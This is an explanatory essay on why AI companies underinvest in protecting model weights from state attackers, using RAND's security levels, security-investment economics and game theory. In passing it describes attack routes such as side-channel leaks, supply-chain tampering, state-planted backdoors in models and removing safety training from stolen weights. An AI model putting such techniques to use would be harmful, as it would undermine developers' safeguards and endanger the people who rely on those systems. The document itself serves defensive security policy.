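# Why AI companies may fail to develop security technology together when no buyer has asked for it

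## What has to be secured, and who would build and buy the protection

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. After training, a developer's most valuable possession is the model weights, a very large file of numbers, because anyone who copies the file can run the model. Protecting it from the most capable intelligence services would require chips, buildings and software that nobody yet sells in usable form. Every developer has a reason to want that protection, but several writers on AI security expect the companies to fall short of developing it. One possible explanation is that no customer, government or regulator has committed to buying or requiring it.

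AI companies may fail to develop security technology together partly because much of the loss from a theft falls on people outside the company. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that do not, and the research it pays for may help those rivals too. Suppliers hesitate to design products without orders, and the work takes years. Security researchers state the first two points outright, while the argument about the missing buyer is partly an inference from economics and other industries.

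### What an attacker gains from the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives two reasons to protect the weights before anything else. First, they combine the results of all the data, algorithms and computing time used in training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Second, they are easier to guard than the ideas behind them. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections, but a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so defenders have a chance to detect or slow their transfer.

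A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only the cost of running the model, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief can also remove safeguards, since many of them are in the weights themselves, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, and anyone who has the file can alter it. In a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) said that his group at the nonprofit Palisade Research had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), theft takes a model out of its developer's control entirely. The new holders would also not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), now give companies a reason to deploy models safely.

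An intruder may prefer to alter the file rather than steal it. An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, gives the example of a foreign state planting a backdoor, a hidden flaw that it could exploit in wartime. A state might also have reason to sabotage a developer's work, even if its own models are just as good. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, rivals will have strong incentives to damage each other's training data and models. Covert damage might at first show up only as poor performance and wasted computing time. A developer that lost weeks or months this way might never catch up.

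### RAND's five security levels

Most of this debate uses terms from RAND's report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff members of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. The levels cover theft, copying and mimicry of weights but not sabotage or hidden modification, so reaching a high level doesn't guarantee protection against either of those.

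| Level | Attack the system should withstand | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities with moderate effort | Weights kept on servers only, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
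| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services, which can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Isolated networks or special devices that hold the weights, eight independent layers |

RAND calls a layer independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed. RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attacker, but for SL5, the highest level, it asks only that someone could plausibly claim this.

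The levels are based on a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access control system and going around it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, indirect access to data or networks, physical access, supply-chain attacks, and recruiting or coercing people. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 in the real world.

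The experts then scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed against a company with only basic security, from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Placing an agent among a company's job candidates scored 1 for criminal groups, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. Eight of the 38 vectors are similarly infeasible for criminals but feasible for states. A company that has prepared thoroughly for criminals may therefore have no defence against these eight vectors.

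RAND's interviewees largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from thinking SL3 measures would stop every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Much of the missing technology is unnecessary if the first view is right, and it will not work if the second is. RAND's benchmarks fall between these views. They synthesize expert judgement, and no one has tested them against a real attack by a state that makes it a top priority.

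### What separates SL5 from good corporate security

The preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at this level as the equivalent of 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Good corporate security concentrates on accounts, software and networks. To defend against such an attacker, a company must also control the signals its machines emit and where every part of them came from.

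Electronic equipment leaks information about the data it is processing through radio waves, sound and small variations in power use. Security agencies use the name TEMPEST for attacks that exploit these leaks. An attacker could use them to steal a short cryptographic key that decrypts the weights or opens the system that stores them, although many experts think the leaks are too slow to carry out terabytes of weights directly. RAND cites researchers who recovered decryption keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000. At SL4 a company keeps sensitive machines away from windows, thin walls and untrusted devices. At SL5 it also adds noise and delays to outgoing signals, makes computing time independent of the values of the weights, and protects its rooms to the standard that the US government requires for top-secret intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues specify radio shielding,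 power conditioning and shielded enclosures for the server racks.

Attackers may tamper with components before the equipment arrives. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used it to read the secret messages of dozens of countries for decades. Good password practices would not have protected those customers. Less sensitive equipment can also give attackers a way in. Thieves entered the network of Target, the American retailer, through its heating and ventilation system. RAND's SL4 calls for an audit of the source code of all hardware and identifies network cards and graphics processors as a particularly large gap. SL5 limits the company to hardware that it develops itself or that highly reliable sources, such as the national security community, have vetted and recommended. Inspectors would also search the isolated machines for drill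 holes and replaced cables, perhaps every week.

A company cannot buy all this today. RAND wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that several of the measures still needed development, though it avoided any that depended on novel research. For models in daily use, RAND prefers a variant of the hardware security module, a sealed unit that banks and certificate authorities use to store cryptographic keys. The variant would hold the model's weights and answer queries without releasing them. RAND knew of no existing example and listed unsolved design questions, such as whether and how one device should be allowed to copy the weights to another. According to IFP's essay, no existing facility can both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against a state's highest-priority operations.

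### Where the companies stand

Published estimates put the leading companies well below that level. Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed in February 2024 that most were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, thought that most were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She added that a few very advanced ones might have started on SL4 and that some were much lower. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly.

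The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3, with some SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved programs run on certain systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits how fast data can leave, but in the network rather than in hardware as SL4 requires. The essay also describes several lapses. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking ability, through access the company had given a contractor. A month earlier Anthropic had accidentally exposed source code for its Claude Code application and information about Mythos Preview. The essay does not claim that anyone copied the weights.

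Together, the three estimates suggest slow progress, but nobody outside the companies can verify them. RAND acknowledges that developers cannot responsibly publish the details of their defences, and RAND's security levels are neither a formal standard nor a compliance regime. RAND also says that judging which real systems meet a given level is difficult and even controversial, so two informed observers may mean different things by "SL3".

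Public records reveal little about whether model weights have been stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were leading at the time, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Both statements can be true if a leak is different from a theft. Neither rules out a theft that went unnoticed or unannounced. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish said he expected that states had already stolen weights, but offered no evidence of a particular case.

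He also thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but were very unlikely to get them to SL5. Companies already have customers who expect protection from criminals, and vendors who sell it. Above that level, protection depends on firms and agencies that a developer does not control.

### Who would build a protected chip, and who would pay

Suppose a developer wants chips that keep the weights unreadable even to someone who has opened the server. The technique is confidential computing: hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated during processing and can prove which code is running. RAND's interviewees agreed overwhelmingly that it was a strategic next step, and RAND set out what it would take to protect weights:

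- The chip's protected area must resist physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside that area and stay there.
- Only audited, signed code may run there, and it may return nothing except the model's answers.

Graphics processors did not meet the first condition in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in NVIDIA's later Blackwell generation. Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on a separate general-purpose processor, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Closing these gaps would involve at least five kinds of organisation. The last column of the table is inferred from who sells and rents such equipment.

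| Party | Its part in the protected chip | Where its money would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Sets the requirement, adapts its software | Investors and users of its models |
| Hyperscaler (a company with very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon or Microsoft) or other data-centre operator | Orders, installs and guards the machines | Rent from the developer |
| Chip maker | Redesigns the processor and its firmware | Chip sales to the operator |
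| Component supplier | Provides memory, tamper sensors and sealed enclosures | Orders from chip and server makers |
| Government | Shares defensive techniques, tests the result, may fund research | Taxes |

The developer would gain most directly from the chip, but it often rents its computers rather than buying the processors. The chip maker would pay for the engineering, yet it loses little if somebody steals a customer's weights. The cloud operator that rents out the computers has many other tenants, few of whom expect an attack by a thousand specialists. RAND suspected that even the isolation required at SL4 was beyond standard cloud service, though a more specialised service might offer it. To provide that service, an operator would have to set aside rooms and staff for a handful of clients.

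Some developers would need cooperation from fewer companies. Google trains models, runs a cloud and designs its own AI processors, so its management could in principle decide on most of the chain. Thiergart and colleagues also describe a method that does not need the chip maker's cooperation, in which a developer runs only fixed blocks of code that it has checked, individually and in combination, for ways to smuggle data out. This may complicate the developer's own software, and it would not protect the chip from someone physically probing it.

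The government has a role because it holds things that no company can buy. According to IFP, US agencies have kept some anti-tamper technology to themselves. IFP wants them to license or release what they can, and to set up laboratories where specialists try to break into AI hardware. It also proposes full-scale, government-owned SL5 data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Thiergart says more generally that SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires the industry and the government to build a solution together.

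### Demand signals and optionality

Each firm in this chain needs a reason to believe that the next one will pay. A demand signal is evidence, strong enough to justify investment, that someone will buy or require a product. Its strength depends on how precisely it states the specification, quantity and date, and on how much the sender would lose by backing out.

A speech about foreign spies settles none of these, and the speaker can drop the subject without consequence. A company's published security policy is somewhat firmer, but the company can usually revise it. IFP's plan for government data centres names a product and a rough price, but it remains a recommendation until a legislature funds it. A research grant pays for a prototype but doesn't commit anyone to ordering the finished chip.

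Contract standards and laws can make buyers need a protection, but they don't specify how many units any one supplier will sell. Their effect also depends on enforcement and on deadlines that legislators may change. An advance market commitment is closer to a sale because it binds the buyer to purchase a stated quantity of a product that does not yet exist, if the product meets a specification. A signed order with a price, a delivery date and a cancellation penalty is an even stronger commitment, and a chip maker can show it to its own suppliers and lenders.

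Much of the demand for SL5 would be unusual because its advocates ask companies for optionality, which means having protections developed and ready to switch on, rather than for immediate adoption of every measure. IFP argues that this does not in itself slow AI progress, since governments or companies could deploy the tools later if models became important enough to national security. Optionality reduces the burden on developers, but it also weakens the signal of demand they send. A developer that may need protected chips only if a future model proves dangerous enough has little reason to commit to buying a specific quantity today, yet the chip maker has to put the protection into the design before it knows whether anyone will switch it on.

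## Losses from theft that the company does not bear

A developer deciding how much to spend on protecting its weights compares the cost of each measure with the losses it would prevent. Even without rivals to worry about, it would normally count only its own losses and ignore those that fall on others, which economists call externalities. A standard model of security spending can estimate how much this reduces spending on protection.

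### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a firm that protects one set of information for one period and cares only about its average outcome. In their notation, L is the money the firm would lose in a breach, multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm adds no protection. Spending z on security lowers that probability from v to S(z). One of the two families of curves they studied in detail has this form:

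S(z) = v / (αz + 1)^β

The constants α and β measure how much protection each dollar buys. The curve falls quickly at first, then flattens without reaching zero. The firm chooses z to minimise its total expected cost, S(z)L + z.

Another dollar of security is worth spending as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. The firm should therefore stop where −S′(z)L = 1, which for this curve means:

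αβvL / (αz + 1)^(β+1) = 1

Solving for z gives the best level of spending:

z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

If αβvL is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing, because even the first dollar saves no more than it costs.

As an invented example, suppose an attack is certain and has an even chance of success, so v = 0.5, and let β = 1 and α = 0.1 per million dollars. The first $10 million of security then halves the attacker's chances, and halving them again takes another $20 million. If a successful theft would cost the company $1 billion, αβvL is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50, and its square root is about 7.07. The company should spend (7.07 − 1)/0.1, or about $61 million, which leaves the attacker a 7 percent chance of success.

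If the theft would also cost other people $9 billion, the total loss is $10 billion, so αβvL is 500 and its square root is about 22.4. The best level of spending then rises to about $214 million, and the attacker's chance of success falls to about 2 percent.

The company has good reason to stop at $61 million, because the last dollar it spends reduces its own expected loss by exactly one dollar. That dollar reduces everyone's expected losses by ten dollars in total, but nine of those ten are saved by people who have no part in setting the budget. Spending the other $153 million would reduce the total expected loss by about $484 million.

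Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added outside damage to the model in 2015, and Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues summarise the result in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (2021). In the original model, a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss it would expect without added security. When damage to outsiders is included, the ceiling on socially worthwhile spending is 37 percent of the combined loss. If outside damage is 172 percent of the firm's own expected loss, that ceiling is about equal to the firm's entire expected loss, since 37 percent of 272 is about 100. Gordon and colleagues suggested that real cases were likely to reach this threshold. In the invented example, outside damage is 900 percent of the company's loss.

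### Security that works only above a threshold

Gordon and Loeb assumed that even a small sum buys some protection. This depends on the firm already having basic security in place, so that new measures carry no fixed cost. If the fixed cost were large enough, they wrote, the firm would invest nothing. They also said the model was "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where the loss could be catastrophic, so applying it to frontier weights goes beyond its stated scope.

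The assumption is least plausible against a top state attacker. A company might close five of the eight routes that RAND's experts considered feasible for states but not for criminals, and still gain very little security if the attacker can use one of the other three. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the attacker's chance of success stays at 50 percent until the company has spent $2 billion and then falls to 10 percent. Spending the $2 billion would save the company 40 percent of its $1 billion loss, or $400 million, so it should spend nothing. If it counted the full $10 billion loss, the same spending would save $4 billion, twice what it costs. A manager who considered the project in steps of $100 million would see no benefit from any step except the last.

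Spending can drop to zero even without a threshold if security is expensive enough. Suppose α is 0.001 on the smooth curve, so that the first *billion* dollars halves the attacker's chances. Under the formula, the company's best choice is then to spend nothing, but it would be to spend about $1.2 billion if the whole $10 billion loss counted.

In the second family of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, protecting very vulnerable information is so expensive that a firm may do better to spend nothing on it. With a potential loss of $400,000 and one particular setting for the productivity of security, they found that a firm should spend nothing if the vulnerability v was below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Their example was a company trying to keep the planned sale of a business unit secret when too many people already knew. A developer could reason the same way about SL5 if it believes that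 a determined state will get in whatever the developer does.

The 37 percent ceiling may not hold in these cases either, because Gordon and Loeb proved it only for their two families of curves. In 2006 Kjell Hausken tried curves of other shapes, including an S-shaped one on which added security spending reduces risk a little at first, then a lot, then a little again. Krutilla and colleagues report that with such shapes optimal spending can exceed 37 percent of the expected loss, and that it may jump rather than rise smoothly as vulnerability grows. In the invented threshold case, the $2 billion is 40 percent of society's expected loss of $5 billion, and spending up to 80 percent of that loss would still be worthwhile.

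In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson objected that Hausken had departed considerably from the original assumptions. Willemson kept those assumptions and still broke the ceiling, with a curve that justified spending close to 50 percent of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raised the figure to close to 100 percent. More important for AI companies, he saw no reason to assume that any of Gordon and Loeb's curves matched a real case. No one has measured the curve for a frontier developer defending against a state, so a threshold remains a plausible guess.

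Small improvements may also have some value below a threshold. Willemson pointed out that the model omits the attacker's costs, which security spending can raise. If better defences mean that a state would need one of its few top-priority operations instead of a routine one, it may choose another target. The company would then benefit even though a top-priority attack would still succeed.

Krutilla and colleagues make a different correction. The original model in effect treats security as an expense used up within the period, but equipment and training last for years. A firm that faces the same loss every year pays only interest and wear on the security assets it owns, so it should own more of them. With interest and wear at a combined 30 percent a year, the company in the first example should hold about $119 million of security assets, or about $398 million if it counted all losses. Both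 figures are higher than in the original model, but the gap between them remains. The correction would be smaller for protection built into AI chips, since new generations arrive every year or so.

### A backdoor that costs nothing in peacetime

The nine-to-one split between outside and private losses was made up, and no published work gives a measured figure to replace it. Nevo does argue that the outside share is large. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the IFP essay that proposed government data centres, he writes that companies now experience "only a fraction of the potential harm" from an attack on their systems. His example is a backdoor that a foreign state places in a model for use in wartime. Until a war begins, the model works normally and customers keep paying, so the company's profits stay the same.

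If the war comes and the state uses the backdoor to disable software that banks, power companies or the armed forces rely on, their losses could be many times the developer's annual security budget. The developer would lose business too, but only if the war happened. That might be years away, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Discounted for the delay and the uncertainty, its loss may be too small to justify any spending. In the first invented example, the company should spend nothing on a risk with an expected cost to itself of $10 million or less.

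The argument depends on the backdoor staying hidden. If researchers found it in peacetime, customers might leave at once, and the company would bear much of the loss. A developer that expects such discoveries has a commercial reason to look for backdoors itself. Nevo does not estimate how likely discovery is, and a state that plants a backdoor for wartime would try to prevent it.

Nevo cites companies' published commitments as of 2025 as evidence that they were not planning to secure their systems robustly. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These commitments fit his argument, since most victims of such an attack would be neither shareholders nor customers. They don't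 prove it, because a company might also promise little because it fears losing ground to competitors, which Nevo lists as a separate cause, or because it doubts it could keep a stronger promise.

### The weights as the company's own property

Nevo concedes that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, so a developer might guard its weights well out of self-interest alone. The $1 billion private loss in the example could also be far too low. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing stock-market listings expected to be among the largest ever, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A theft that worried investors just before a listing could cost the owners a great deal.

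We can use the first invented example to see how much would change if the company itself lost more from a theft, while the total loss stayed at $10 billion. The last column is the company's spending plus the expected loss that remains for everyone combined.

| Loss the company counts | Its spending | Attacker's chance | Total expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $61 million | 7.1% | $768 million |
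| $2 billion | $90 million | 5.0% | $590 million |
| $5 billion | $148 million | 3.2% | $464 million |
| $10 billion | $214 million | 2.2% | $437 million |

Raising the private loss from $1 billion to $2 billion closes only about a fifth of the gap in spending, but it removes more than half of the avoidable cost. Raising it to $5 billion removes more than nine-tenths. If security works as the smooth curve assumes, a company that bears only half of the damage can still eliminate most of the avoidable cost by acting in its own interest.

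With the $2 billion threshold, the company's incentive to spend is much weaker. A company that stands to lose $2 billion would save only $800 million by reaching the threshold, so it should still spend nothing. It breaks even only when its own loss reaches $5 billion. The property argument is therefore strongest for ordinary security, where each measure helps a little, and weaker for SL5, where most of the benefit may come only with the last measures.

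A developer's loss from theft depends on what the thief does. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer can go on selling access to the model. It loses revenue only if the thief competes for its customers or news of the theft drives them away. An intelligence service that secretly used a stolen model, for example to find flaws in foreign software, would take no customers. Sabotage does harm the developer directly, by ruining a training run and setting its work back by months.

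The commercial value of any one model also fades quickly. According to Gertz and Kilcrease, a leading model usually faces a more capable closed competitor and a freely available one of similar ability within a few months. A developer has less reason to spend heavily to protect a model that will soon earn little. But by then a thief also has less reason to steal it, so the harm to outsiders may shrink too. Outsiders' losses would remain much larger than the company's mainly where the harm continues after sales fall, as with a backdoor in software that hospitals or armies still use.

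Rivals can also copy part of a model's ability without stealing the weights, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reported distillation by Chinese companies, and Gertz and Kilcrease write that these three developers are introducing technical measures to limit it. These measures show that developers defend their property when a competitor might take their customers. Distillation also reduces the value to developers of perfectly protecting the weights, because rivals could still copy some of the model's ability by using the product.

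### Customers, investors and insurers

Losses that fall on outsiders would be less of a problem if those outsiders could make the company take them into account, for instance by refusing to buy from an insecure developer. Gertz and Kilcrease examined this kind of pressure, drawing on dozens of confidential interviews with AI and chip companies, business users, investors and officials. They focused on the misuse of AI and systems that behave in unintended ways, rather than the theft of weights by states, so applying their findings to SL5 requires a further inference.

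Business customers are likely to be AI companies' largest source of revenue and to care more about safety than consumers do. A power company that uses AI faces regulators, possible lawsuits and damage to its reputation if a system fails, so it has reason to ask whether a model is reliable and whether its own data are safe. It has much less reason to ask whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights, because the model would still work as before. A hidden backdoor would threaten the power company directly, but to demand better protection it would need to be able to tell which developers are well protected. Gertz and Kilcrease found that businesses already struggle to judge risk from the technical summaries that developers publish with their models, and developers cannot safely publish the details of their defences against states.

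Gertz and Kilcrease think consumers exert even less pressure. People may worry about a breach that exposes their personal information, but they are unlikely to pay to lower risks to the whole country. Government buyers are the most likely to consider catastrophic risks, and their purchasing rules could require companies to address them. Models that a company keeps for its own use have no outside customers. A developer may see less need to safeguard such a model, although it could be the developer's most capable one and could still leak.

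Investors have a more direct interest, since a theft could reduce the value of their shares. Gertz and Kilcrease mainly discuss the pressure investors could apply if they had better information. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to explain when companies must tell investors about the risks of misuse and unintended behaviour. They give no example of investors rewarding a developer for security against states, and they describe investors as willing to keep putting billions of dollars into AI companies in the hope of later returns.

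Insurers could charge companies more for weak security. According to *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017), the US Department of Homeland Security hoped that they would base premiums on how well each customer protected itself. But Gertz and Kilcrease report that some major insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies because they cannot measure the risks, and that specialised cover remains underdeveloped. That cover is for harm from using AI. Insurance against the theft of model weights by a state would be even harder to price, because there is no public record of confirmed cases from which to estimate how often it happens.

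Even a well-priced insurance policy would leave most of the externality in place, because an insurer pays for what its customer loses or owes to others. The premium therefore reflects damage to outsiders only where the law makes the developer liable for it. Insurance can also replace security. Krutilla and colleagues describe a 2020 model by Mazzoccoli and Naldi in which investing in security lowers a firm's premium, but under some conditions the firm still does best to buy insurance and spend nothing on security.

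## Why companies wait for their rivals to move first

Even a developer that weighed every loss to outsiders could decide against strict security if its rivals went without it. Protecting against state attackers takes time as well as money, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to companies that don't. Whether strict security is worthwhile for a developer therefore depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

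### How strict security slows the work

AI research involves many people running experiments on the same models, and strict security limits what each of them can do. If a researcher wants to examine a model in a way that SL3's restricted interfaces do not allow, they have to wait until someone builds and approves a new tool.

Isolated networks are a heavier burden. An engineer on one can't download a software library or send results to a colleague outside, and somebody has to inspect each file that crosses the boundary. Anthropic wrote in its public roadmap of safety goals in May 2026 that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October the company was running workloads in prototype environments to measure how much these would reduce productivity, but its update gave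 no figure.

Background checks reduce the number of people a company can hire. In an interview published as ChinaTalk's *Energy*, the host, Jordan Schneider, argued that American laboratories need Chinese nationals, and that counterintelligence checks on every new AI PhD would leave the country without an AI ecosystem. He may be exaggerating, but a developer that vetted its staff much more strictly than its rivals would probably lose some candidates to them.

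Some security measures also reduce what a company gets out of its chips. SL5 requires computing time to be independent of the weights, which rules out shortcuts such as skipping multiplications by zero. If vetting new hardware for SL5 takes a year, the company trains on last year's processors while its rivals use the new ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that all this slows a company's work by 20 percent. In a year, the company would complete what an unburdened rival completes in under ten months. Gertz and Kilcrease found that a leading model usually has a more capable competitor within a few months, so the company could lose its lead. If both companies slowed down by 20 percent, their order would stay the same. Tim Fist of IFP said in the same ChinaTalk interview that a company that invests adequately in security risks falling behind competitors that do not.

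The size of that risk depends on how valuable it is to be first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, notes that a company entering a market later can use the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer regulation. Some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of arriving first, so the paper presents its analysis as one of pessimistic scenarios in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. It adds that AI development may be a race without a finish line, in which companies compete to stay ahead. A leader in such a race has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows, so the pressure to do so is greatest when several developers are close together.

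### A game between two companies

Two similar hypothetical developers, A and B, must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to adopt strict security. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B secures | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A secures | 7, 7 | 2, 8 |
| A does not | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

If both companies secure their models, each gets a payoff of 7, because thefts become rarer and neither falls behind. If neither does, the risk of theft reduces both payoffs to 5. If only one does, it gets 2, because the work delays it and it loses customers to its rival, which gets 8.

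If company B develops security technology, company A gets a payoff of 8 by abstaining and 7 by developing it too. If B abstains, A gets 5 by abstaining and 2 by developing it alone. So A should abstain whatever it expects B to do, and the same holds for B. Each ends up with 5, although both could have had 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because even a company that is certain its rival will develop the technology does better by abstaining.

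Somebody therefore has to change the payoffs, for example by enforcing a rule that penalizes any company that abstains. If the penalty is more than 3 points, securing is the better choice for a company whatever its rival does. If it is between 1 and 3 points, securing is the better choice only for a company that expects its rival to secure too.

Now suppose that a company that abstains alone gets 6 instead of 8, perhaps because it loses government contracts or becomes the easiest target for thieves. If B secures, A now prefers to secure too, since 7 is more than 6. If B abstains, A still prefers to abstain. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate but only if it expects the other to do so. If p is the probability, in A's view, that B will secure, then securing pays for A when:

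7p + 2(1 − p) > 6p + 5(1 − p)

This simplifies to 4p > 3, so p must be above 0.75. A company that thinks its rival is 70 percent likely to secure should still wait, even though both would be better off if neither waited.

Cooperation in the assurance game requires credible evidence that the other company will act, but no threat of punishment. If A adopted strict security first, in a way that B could see and A could not easily reverse, B's best reply would be to follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, B's best reply would be not to follow, which would give B 8 points and A 2.

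The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will secure. Suppose A has four rivals, and any one of them could overtake it by abstaining. If A thinks they decide independently, it must believe each is about 93 percent likely to secure to be 75 percent confident that all four will.

Companies can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma because they face the same choice with each new generation of models. Suppose each company secures until it sees the other abstain, and then abstains for good. Compared with continued cooperation, a company that abstains gains 1 point in the first round and loses 2 points in every later one. Cooperation can last if each company values the next round more than a third as much as the present one. If a company takes three rounds to notice that its rival has abstained, this threshold rises to about 69 percent.

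Companies have reason to worry that they would be slow to detect a rival neglecting security. According to AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the safety practices of AI companies, a developer cannot simply demonstrate how secure it is, so its competitors will reasonably worry that it is cutting corners. Even a company that has done the security work may find it hard to reassure a rival.

### Five conditions for cooperation

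Askell and colleagues list five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on responsible development. Each matches a number in the assurance game. The last column shows how changing one payoff by two points would affect the 75 percent threshold.

| Condition | Number in the game | Effect of an example change |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p, the expected probability that the rival secures | A higher p brings the company closer to the threshold |
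| Shared upside | 7 for securing together | Raising it to 9 lowers the threshold to 50 percent |
| Low exposure | 2 for securing alone | Raising it to 4 lowers the threshold to 50 percent |
| Low advantage | 6 for abstaining alone | Cutting it to 4 lowers the threshold to 50 percent |
| Shared downside | 5 when neither secures | Cutting it to 3 lowers the threshold to 50 percent |

Building protections that can be switched on later would mainly reduce the risk of moving first. A developer's researchers can work at full speed until it switches the protections on, so if its rivals never follow, it has lost some money but little time. That should make it easier to get companies to prepare for SL5 than to operate at it.

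The payoffs can include more than profit. Askell and colleagues analyse companies as caring only about profit, but consider this an implausible worst case, because owners and employees also care about whom their products harm. An executive who would regret a theft from the whole industry may value abstaining alone at 6, where a pure profit-seeker would value it at 8. Askell and colleagues also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. In the game, a developer that assumes the worst about its rivals lowers its estimate of p and abstains.

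Nobody has measured these payoffs for real developers, so economic theory cannot determine which game they are playing. The game may also differ between security measures, as a model of airline security shows.

### When a thief can go to another developer

A state that wants to steal a frontier model can target any company that has one. Suppose five companies have comparable models, and a state attacks all of them with a 50 percent chance of success against each. If the attempts are independent, the state has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one model. If one company cuts its own risk to 10 percent, the state's overall chance falls only to 94 percent. If the other four companies have already made the same cut, the fifth company's cut lowers the overall chance from 67 to 41 percent. In this example, a company's protection benefits the public about ten times as much when its rivals are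 protected too.

The first company's effort is worth even less if the attacker can find the easiest target in advance. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, published in 2004, calls this the weakest-link case. Company 1 puts in effort x₁ at a cost of c₁ per unit and gains v₁ if the defence holds. The probability P of success depends only on the lower of the two efforts, so the company's expected payoff is:

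P(min(x₁, x₂))v₁ − c₁x₁

Neither company gains by doing more than the other, so each matches its rival's effort up to the most it would want to spend. Every shared level of effort from zero up to the limit of the less willing company is therefore stable. The highest of these levels is best for both, and Varian considers it the natural outcome. If the companies act in turn and the second can see what the first did, the highest level is the only outcome. This is another argument for moving first when rivals can see the move.

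Even in the best voluntary outcome, companies make no more effort than the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost wants to make. Suppose four developers pay 1 for each unit of effort while a fifth, with older data centres, pays 4, and all benefit equally. The group does best if all five continue until another unit from everyone is worth only 1.6 to each of them, which is their average cost. But the fifth company will stop when another unit is worth 4 to it, unless the others pay part of its costs. Varian shows that when costs differ, adding more parties tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, since each newcomer may have higher costs than all the others. If the companies are all identical, they choose the level that is best for the group, although that level doesn't take into account people outside it.

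Kunreuther and Heal (2002) studied the same problem among airlines in *Interdependent Security*. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 arrived in a transferred bag. In their example, an airline that doesn't screen bags has a 10 percent chance (p) of accepting a bomb itself and a 20 percent chance (q) of receiving one from a partner that doesn't screen either. A bombing costs 1,000 (L), and a second one would not add to the loss.

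If the partner screens its bags, screening saves the airline pL, or 100. If the partner does not, screening saves only pL(1 − q), or 80, because in a fifth of the cases a bomb from the partner would have destroyed the plane anyway. If both start screening, each saves 280. The cost of screening then determines which game they are in:

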